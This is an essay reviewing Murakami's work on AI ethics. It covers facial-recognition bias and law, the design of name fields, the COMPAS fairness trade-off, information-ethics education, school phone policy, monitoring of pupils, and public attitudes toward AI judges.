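Murakami gave a talk in 2018 on privacy concerns about household robots in Japan, but again only its title is on record. A later case shows why the subject matters. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that workers labelling images from test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner had shared some of the images online, including one of a woman on the toilet. The manufacturer, iRobot, said the testers had agreed to the recording. But a tester's agreement can't cover every guest, and the leak came from the kind of cheap data work that Murakami criticises.

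In public places, it is often unclear what counts as personal data. Japanese law protects information that can identify a particular person, but *人工知能と倫理* (2016), a JSAI journal article, pointed out that whether information can do so depends on how good the classifier is. A blurred face that is anonymous today may be identifiable next year. The article also suggested that people might need a right to have trivial offences overlooked, since cameras could detect every one.

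Murakami asks the audience how far a state may watch people. One answer is that the safety of the majority justifies harm to some citizens and foreigners, and the other is that everyone's freedom limits surveillance. Taking the first answer too far leads to what Murakami calls "new totalitarianism". The definition covers any violation of individual rights for the good of the whole, which is so broad that it might include a short quarantine. A workable rule also needs to account for how serious the interference is and whether the person can challenge it.

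Murakami says that American face recognition systems make more errors on people who aren't white men because the training data contains fewer of their faces, whereas Chinese systems distinguish Asian faces well. A 2019 study by the American standards agency NIST broadly supports this. It found that many algorithms made far more false matches on Asian and African American faces than on white ones, while several Chinese algorithms made few false matches on East Asian faces.

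Murakami adds that China uses this accuracy to sort people by ethnic group in support of assimilation. More balanced data would therefore solve only part of the problem, because a system that recognises members of a minority accurately can be more dangerous to them than one that fails.

### Names that don't fit the form

Murakami's account of discrimination by data begins with the social model of disability, which holds that people are disabled by exclusion from social life and not only by the condition of their bodies. A wheelchair user who has to make a long detour is at a disadvantage because of the building's design. Murakami thinks data fields can exclude people in the same way.

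Passports are the main example. Some Japanese people use a name other than their registered one, and their passports show it in brackets. International rules for passport data don't provide for brackets, so a border system may not match the bracketed name with a ticket or visa. Murakami adds that Japan's vaccination certificate app accepted such names for domestic use but not for travel abroad. People from countries that don't limit the length of names can have names too long for the form.

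Japanese law requires married couples to share a surname, and in more than nine out of ten couples the wife gives hers up. Many women keep using their old name at work. A programmer who leaves brackets out of a database may never have thought about women, yet most of the resulting trouble falls on them. This is what Murakami means by data design bringing back discrimination that already exists in an institution.

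The example also shows how little one programmer can do. Allowing brackets in one airline's database won't help if the passport chip leaves them out. Changing the international standard would help everyone with this problem but would require border agencies around the world to update their systems. Letting couples keep separate surnames would remove the problem for many Japanese women, but not for people with very long names.

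Murakami says cost is no longer a reasonable excuse for leaving such fields unchanged. That is too strong as a general rule, since a change can be expensive and help few people. But designers often count only their own costs and ignore the hours travellers spend explaining their names.

Murakami's other example is the "X" gender marker. According to the slides, at least 15 countries allow it on passports, including the United States from October 2021. The American government stopped issuing X passports in 2025, and the Supreme Court let that policy take effect while litigation continued. The marker may also expose its holder to hostility from border officers, so it works best when it is optional.

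### Should developers bar the problematic data?

Murakami ends the lecture by claiming that training on large amounts of data brings in society's existing prejudices, that no technique can yet remove them, and that removal is probably impossible. Murakami says that, for the time being, Europe and others have banned the use of problematic data.

The main objection is that barring a sensitive attribute can hide a bias without removing it. Haruka Maeda (2021), in *アルゴリズムの判断はいつ差別になるのか* ("When do an algorithm's judgments become discrimination?"), discusses COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS didn't take race as an input, but in 2016 the news organisation ProPublica followed up more than 7,000 people in Broward County, Florida, and found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants high risk about twice as often as white ones. ProPublica could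 discover this only because the sheriff's office had recorded race.

The company behind COMPAS, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both sides could be right, as an example with invented numbers shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| People labelled high risk | 50 | 25 |
| Of those labelled, share who reoffend | 30 of 50 (60%) | 15 of 25 (60%) |
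| Of those who don't reoffend, share labelled high risk | 20 of 50 (40%) | 10 of 75 (13%) |

The label means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who won't reoffend is three times as likely to receive it. Maeda cites a proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that no scoring system can satisfy both kinds of fairness unless it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates.

This partly supports Murakami, because no technique can remove every kind of bias at once. But it doesn't follow that developers should bar the data. COMPAS didn't use race, but it still had other information that varied with race, just as a lender can exclude a minority by using addresses. Leaving out an attribute can even create unfairness. Women reoffend less often than men with similar records, so a risk score that ignores sex can overstate the danger women pose.

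Maeda doubts that mathematics can settle whether COMPAS discriminates, and turns to the philosopher Deborah Hellman. Hellman holds that wrongful discrimination demeans people, which requires both a message that they are inferior and the power to impose it. Maeda argues that an algorithm can meet both conditions even if no one bears ill will. A risk score can repeat the stereotype of black people as criminals, and a court that uses the score gives that message force. On this view, people can object before anyone has measured the harm, which fits Murakami's concern about people who discriminate without noticing.

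Murakami could answer that the ban is a stopgap and that some problems shouldn't have a technical solution. That answer is convincing when the use itself is wrong, such as when a state sorts people by ethnicity to assimilate them. For a hospital or a lender, a better rule would keep ethnicity out of individual decisions unless there is a good reason to use it, and let auditors use it under strict controls to check for bias.

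### The law since the lecture

European law now comes close to that rule. The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems. It also proposed delaying the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or later. Murakami therefore oversimplifies in saying that Europe has banned problematic data.

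The lecture also overstates Western bans on face recognition. Since February 2025 the AI Act has barred police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find certain victims and missing people, prevent imminent attacks or locate suspects in serious crimes. It also bans systems that infer a person's race or sexual orientation from biometric data, apart from some police uses and the labelling of datasets. This second ban most directly addresses the danger Murakami sees in China.

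Murakami's list of American bans on private use needs correcting too. Of the four places named, only Portland restricted shops, restaurants and hotels. San Francisco and Boston restricted their own city agencies, and New York State's two-year moratorium applied to schools.

The European school cases in the slides are more instructive. In 2019 the Swedish regulator fined a school for taking attendance by face recognition, because pupils couldn't freely refuse. Murakami contrasts this with Scottish school canteens, where about 97 per cent of parents had reportedly agreed to face scans at the till. In 2023, however, the British regulator found that the council had probably broken data protection law, so a high rate of agreement didn't guarantee that the scans were lawful.

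Murakami fairly calls Japan's regulation of face recognition loose. Under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, facial feature data counts as personal information, but a business can generally collect it without consent if it specifies the purpose and makes it known. It normally needs consent to collect data on race, creed, social status, medical history and criminal records. In 2021 East Japan Railway stopped using face recognition to look for some former prisoners in its stations because of press criticism, not because a law forced it to. The privacy regulator's January 2026 reform plan proposed stronger duties for facial data, but also proposed dropping the consent requirement for data used only to produce statistics, a category that includes some AI development.

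Murakami also asks whether Japan can keep its status as "GDPR compliant", a reference to the EU's data protection regulation. More precisely, Japan has an adequacy decision, a finding that its data protection is essentially equivalent to the EU's, which lets firms send personal data from the EU without extra safeguards. The European Commission adopted the decision in 2019 for transfers to private businesses and kept it after a first review in 2023. Japanese firms must follow supplementary rules for European data, including stricter treatment of information about sexual orientation and trade union membership. Murakami notes that Switzerland's own list of adequate countries largely matched the EU's but left out Japan and South Korea.

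## What should schools, universities and policymakers do?

Murakami's papers on education start from the problem that most people will use AI without learning how it works. Murakami wrote the main ones with Takeo Tatsumi and Takushi Otani, who also worked on the responsibility grant.

### What to teach about machines

In *未来の情報倫理教育* ("Information ethics education in the future"), Tatsumi, Murakami and Otani (2015) discussed a prediction that machines would surpass human intelligence around 2045. They considered imagined cases from after that date and asked what information ethics would be and how people could learn it. A class can discuss such machines without accepting "the singularity argument", which was later dismissed in the responsibility grant.

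Their next paper is more useful to a teacher. In *人工知能とロボットの社会における情報教育の役割* ("The role of information education in a society of AI and robots"), Tatsumi, Murakami and Otani (2016) made three points:

- Many users don't know how a system works, or have given up trying to find out, and tend to accept its results even when the system is not accountable for them. Information education should counter this.
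- Everyone should have the chance to learn statistical inference, because systems that rely on it can't eliminate error.
- Researchers in the field need a "producer's ethics", and information education should include it.

An invented example shows why statistics matters. A school runs 1,000 essays through a program that detects AI writing. Pupils wrote 900 of them and AI wrote 100. The program catches 90 of the AI essays and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the honest ones, which is 45 essays. The chance that a flagged essay is honest is therefore:

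45 / (45 + 90) = 1/3

A teacher who knows only that an AI-detection program is right about honest essays 95 per cent of the time could easily punish the wrong pupils. A higher threshold for flagging essays would protect more honest pupils but let more AI essays through.

But the teacher can't work out from statistics which 45 pupils are innocent. That requires evidence about each essay, which is one reason Murakami also asks for human readability. Better AI may make the first point harder to teach, since people check less when mistakes are rare. No school course will enable a patient to audit a hospital's software, so a lot depends on the producer's ethics.

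Yasunari Harada joined the three to write "Ethics of Information Education for Living with Robots" (2017), a peer-reviewed article in the *ORBIT Journal*. Murakami also chaired a conference session on the same theme that year. The session's outline, CEPE/ETHICOMP's *Living with Robots* (2017), warns that people who struggle with technology may become more alienated as it spreads. It recommends that machines learn the ways of life that children pick up through experience, and that education prepare people for the machines.

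The responsibility grant also covered moral education. NII's final report says that schools should match moral dilemmas to each group of learners, and lists classifying dilemmas by educational level as an aim. Murakami later argued that the point of the trolley problem is that one can't choose. If so, a lesson that marks pupils on their choice misses the point of the problem.

### Smartphones and the ethics of care

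Many Japanese schools teach "information morals" (情報モラル), which covers good conduct online, in the same crime prevention programme as the dangers of drugs. In *Ethics of Care in ICT education*, Murakami (2021) objects that this treats smartphones as if they invited crime, and compares restricting devices to strictly punishing drug use. Murakami suggests responding to "smartphone addiction" by caring for the people involved rather than restricting their devices.

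The ethics of care starts from relationships and the needs of the particular people in a situation, rather than from universal rules as much moral theory does. Jun Sakamoto (坂本, 2026), who studies digital citizenship education at Hosei University, traces it to the psychologist Carol Gilligan. In 1982 Gilligan criticised Lawrence Kohlberg's six-stage scale of moral development, on which women tended to score at the third stage because they judged in terms of relationships. The political theorist Joan Tronto later divided care into four steps: noticing a need, taking responsibility for it, doing the work and seeing how the person responds.

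If a 14-year-old messages friends until two in the morning, confiscating the phone stops the messages. Someone following Tronto's steps would also find out whether the pupil is lonely, afraid of missing a group chat or avoiding a quarrel at home, and would later check whether the help had worked.

Murakami's proposal also covers adults under pressure to raise "good children". Sakamoto quotes the paper's hypothesis that these adults create smartphone dependence themselves. If so, Murakami argues, caring for them could break the pattern. One of the paper's English keywords is "factitious disorder", the psychiatric term for feigning or producing an illness. Murakami may be thinking of the form in which a carer produces the illness in someone else.

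The hypothesis is conditional, and the abstract gives no data for it. Other work gives some support to the criticism of current teaching. In a history of the term "information morals", Yasuhiro Koto (古藤) says that the lessons have had almost no effect, although the national curriculum requires them at every level. Koto's opening example is a 17-year-old arrested in 2016 for breaking into Saga prefecture's school information system, but one determined hacker is poor evidence about ordinary pupils.

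A better test is what pupils learn. Sakamoto describes a 2015 lesson in which junior high school pupils used cards to compare which words and online habits upset them. Questionnaires before and after the lesson showed that they had become more aware of how they might hurt others. But their comments were mostly about using messaging apps "correctly", and Sakamoto concludes that the lesson stopped at Tronto's first step. Sakamoto also reports British research in which 18 primary school pupils interviewed one another about life online. They wanted practical ways to deal with unkindness, beyond general safety lessons.

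### The case for restricting phones

A limit on phones in class is much milder than a drug law, and it can solve a problem that care for individuals can't. If only one pupil puts their phone away, they miss the group chat, but if everyone has to, nobody is left out. Companies also design apps to hold attention, and supporting parents doesn't change the design.

The evidence on school phone bans is mixed. In *Ill Communication*, Louis-Philippe Beland and Richard Murphy (2016) compared English schools before and after they banned phones. Test scores rose by about 6 per cent of a standard deviation overall and by about 14 per cent among the lowest achievers. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 30 English schools and found no difference in pupils' mental wellbeing between those with strict phone policies and those with permissive ones. Their study looked at a single period, so it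 can't rule out that the strict schools had more problems to begin with.

The results from Florida are the most relevant to Murakami's fear of punitive enforcement. David Figlio and Umut Özek (2025), in *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, found that suspensions rose in the first year of a ban, especially among Black pupils, and that test scores improved in the second.

Excluding children from the internet entirely is harder to defend. Sakamoto cites the psychologist Sonia Livingstone, who distinguishes risk from harm and argues that children develop resilience by facing some risk. Restricting access can also deprive them of the internet's benefits.

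Japan restricts children's use of some devices while providing others. In 2020 the education ministry kept its general rule against bringing phones to primary school but let junior high schools allow them under conditions. Meanwhile, a national programme was giving every pupil a school computer or tablet. Kagawa prefecture's ordinance of the same year sets a guideline of 60 minutes of gaming on school days for children. It makes parents responsible for keeping to the guideline but sets no penalty. If Murakami is right about pressure on parents, the ordinance adds to it.

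A sensible school could combine the two approaches by keeping phones out of lessons, avoiding suspension as a penalty and finding out why some pupils can't stop using them. Takahiro Haga, Murakami's colleague on a current grant, has a view that allows for this combination. Sakamoto reports that Haga describes justice as the foundation and care as the bridge.

### Generative AI in the classroom

Japan's education ministry treats generative AI differently from phones. Its December 2024 guidelines let schools use AI where it serves the purpose of a lesson. The ministry asks teachers to consider pupils' stage of development and check each service's age limits, and it leaves final decisions to people. It also tells schools to teach pupils that the output can be wrong, much as Tatsumi, Murakami and Otani recommended in 2016.

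The use of AI in schools seems to be growing. 日本教育情報化振興会 (2026), an association that promotes computing in schools, expects further growth now that age limits are gone. One of its prize-winning projects used AI to help children who struggle with conversation to communicate, and to turn their drawings into video. The association picked its best examples, so they don't show what happens in a typical class, but a complete ban would deprive some pupils of this kind of help.

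In *初等中等教育における倫理的・法的・社会的課題に関する教育（ELSI教育）*, Nagayoshi Nakazono (中園) wants schools to teach the ethical, legal and social issues of AI as a way to guide the technology rather than hold it back. Teachers would first have to understand the issues themselves. Murakami takes a similar position but puts more weight on adults' own needs.

### Watching pupils in order to help them

Murakami is one of six co-investigators on a project, led by Kazuhiro Aoyama of Aichi University of Education, to develop AI that monitors pupils' activity in class. The project also covers teacher training. It has 17.29 million yen in funding and runs from April 2025 to March 2029, according to its page in KAKEN, the national grants database, titled *Development of AI for Monitoring Students' Activity States Using Non-invasive Data Measurement*. The page doesn't specify which part of the work is Murakami's.

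The project fits a wider policy. NIER (2026), the national institute for educational policy research, says that since 2023 the education ministry has promoted daily "mental health observation", in which pupils enter their mood, physical condition and worries on their school devices, to detect distress that teachers would miss. NIER also lists unsolved problems, including how to interpret the data, how to share it within a school and how much work it creates for staff. The ministry (文部科学省, 2026) has also supported five trials of advanced technology and education data, including one run by Saitama City's board of education.

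In Tronto's terms, such systems help with noticing a need, but they don't supply an adult with the time and skill to respond. A school that collects data without adding staff may only identify more unhappy children without helping them.

Pupils can leave a mood question blank or answer "fine", but they can't easily stop a sensor from measuring how attentive they look. The Swedish school fined over face recognition had the same problem. A "non-invasive" sensor doesn't intrude on the body, but it may still intrude on privacy. A fair trial of these sensors would let pupils opt out without penalty and would not use the data for grading or discipline.

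### What universities should teach

From 2019 Murakami turned to university education. NII lists a 2019 paper on trends in AI and data science education and a 2021 talk on teaching ELSI to graduate students through a course called "Ethics of Advanced Science and Technology", but doesn't describe the content of either. *データサイエンス・人工知能のELSIと大学教育* (村上, 2021), an invited talk, linked ELSI to the liberal arts and to digital citizenship, which means taking part in society actively and responsibly through digital technology. Rikkyo's centre for general education published a related symposium talk in 2022.

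An online symposium in July 2021, 電子情報通信学会SITE研究会's *「データサイエンスのELSIと教育」シンポジウム* (2021), is a better guide to the likely content. It brought together lecturers from an Open University of Japan course on mathematics, data science and AI. Murakami was probably one of the speakers, since the summit that hosted the symposium included a talk by Murakami called "What is the ELSI of data science?"

The lecturers taught the part of the course called *kokoroe* (心得), roughly "things to bear in mind". The name comes from a national model curriculum of 2020, meant for students in every subject. It has separate parts on how society uses data, on basic data skills and on precautions. The precautions include:

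- bias in data and algorithms
- personal data protection, including the EU's rules
- accountability
- information security

The government aimed to reach about 500,000 students a year by 2025. At that scale, teaching ethics separately is convenient, because a university can add a few recorded lectures without changing its statistics teaching. But the separation has a drawback in cases like the essay detector, where a student needs arithmetic to see that a third of the flagged pupils are innocent and ethics to decide whether a school may act on a flag. Teaching both in one exercise would be closer to the 2016 paper, which treats statistics as part of learning to live with AI.

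### Talks to policymakers

Murakami has spoken at two events linked to government. On 14 March 2017, Murakami joined a panel, under the title "ELSI in AI: educational needs in Japan", at the communications ministry's international forum on the "AI network society" at the University of Tokyo. In 2018, Murakami gave an invited talk on the philosophical and ethical problems of AI in Japanese society at a public symposium of the Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists. NII's entries list the titles and hosts but not what was said, and they list no seat on a government committee.

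The ministry's advisers published draft principles for AI research and development four months after the forum, and these later contributed to Japan's guidelines for business. The timing alone doesn't show that Murakami influenced the principles.

### Japan's AI law and business guidelines

Japan's first AI law came into full force in September 2025. It created a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and required a national AI plan. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and give guidance, but the law has no fines for misuse of AI.

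The AI Guidelines for Business, which two ministries issued in April 2024 and have since revised, are more specific. They are voluntary and address developers, providers and business users separately. Their principles include fairness, privacy, transparency, accountability and education.

This arrangement covers only the first half of Murakami's sequence from norm to law, since no general statute yet makes the norms binding. Supporters can say that voluntary rules are easier to revise as the technology changes. However, a firm can ignore them with few consequences unless it also breaks an existing law, such as the one on personal data. Murakami's call for legislation on the professional ethics of informatics also remains unmet, since the AI law doesn't regulate the profession.

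Murakami is also wary of ethics as policy. The AIST slides say Europe is trying to use "ethics" strategically. That may be a fair remark about trade, but a rule can serve European industry and still protect people.

Murakami's other current grant on information ethics is for "Beyond Governance Ethics", a project in which researchers question governance itself. Otani leads it, and Murakami is one of seven co-investigators. KAKEN lists a budget of 18.46 million yen for April 2024 to March 2027 and keywords including freedom of expression, tolerance and digital authoritarianism.

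A 2024 panel by Soichiro Morishita, Murakami and Otani discussed a closely related problem, the moderation of online content. According to its outline, social networks need to remove some false or harmful material, but companies may also remove material for profit or to manipulate information. The panel's other main example was an exhibition of censored art in Aichi, which closed after three days in 2019 because of threats. In both cases, someone other than a court decided what the public could see. A voluntary guideline for platforms to limit harm can therefore restrict speech without a vote in parliament.

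### Would people accept an AI judge?

The most detailed recent evidence on policy from Murakami's circle comes from Toshihiro Urahigashi, a doctoral student whom Murakami supervises, who led a project on AI in criminal justice in the 2025 academic year. In *刑事司法分野へのAI導入の可能性* ("The possibility of introducing AI into criminal justice"), Urahigashi (浦東, 2026) analysed discussions among members of the public at philosophy cafés.

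In general terms, 56.7 per cent of participants supported AI judges, but support fell to 11.7 per cent in cases where they expected empathy from the judge, such as a crime committed out of poverty. Participants were more favourable when the concern was wrongful conviction, because they hoped AI would be consistent and less biased. For the death penalty and other irreversible outcomes, they wanted a human to take responsibility for the final decision.

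Lawmakers would do better to poll people about each task an AI judge might perform, such as checking evidence or passing sentence, than to ask only "Do you support AI judges?" A fall of 45 percentage points suggests that the general question would mislead them, though people who choose to attend a philosophy café may not be typical of the public. Urahigashi acknowledges that the project hasn't worked out how courts, developers and regulators should share responsibility. Murakami is the last of four authors on the resulting article, "Contextual Justice" (2026).

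A second study, co-written by Tomoya Mukai but not Murakami, examined about 670,000 YouTube comments on crime videos. Comments that expressed fear of crime or called for harsher punishment were more likely to attract likes. The data covers only one platform and one year, but it gives legislators a reason not to treat the most-liked comments as the public's considered view of sentencing.
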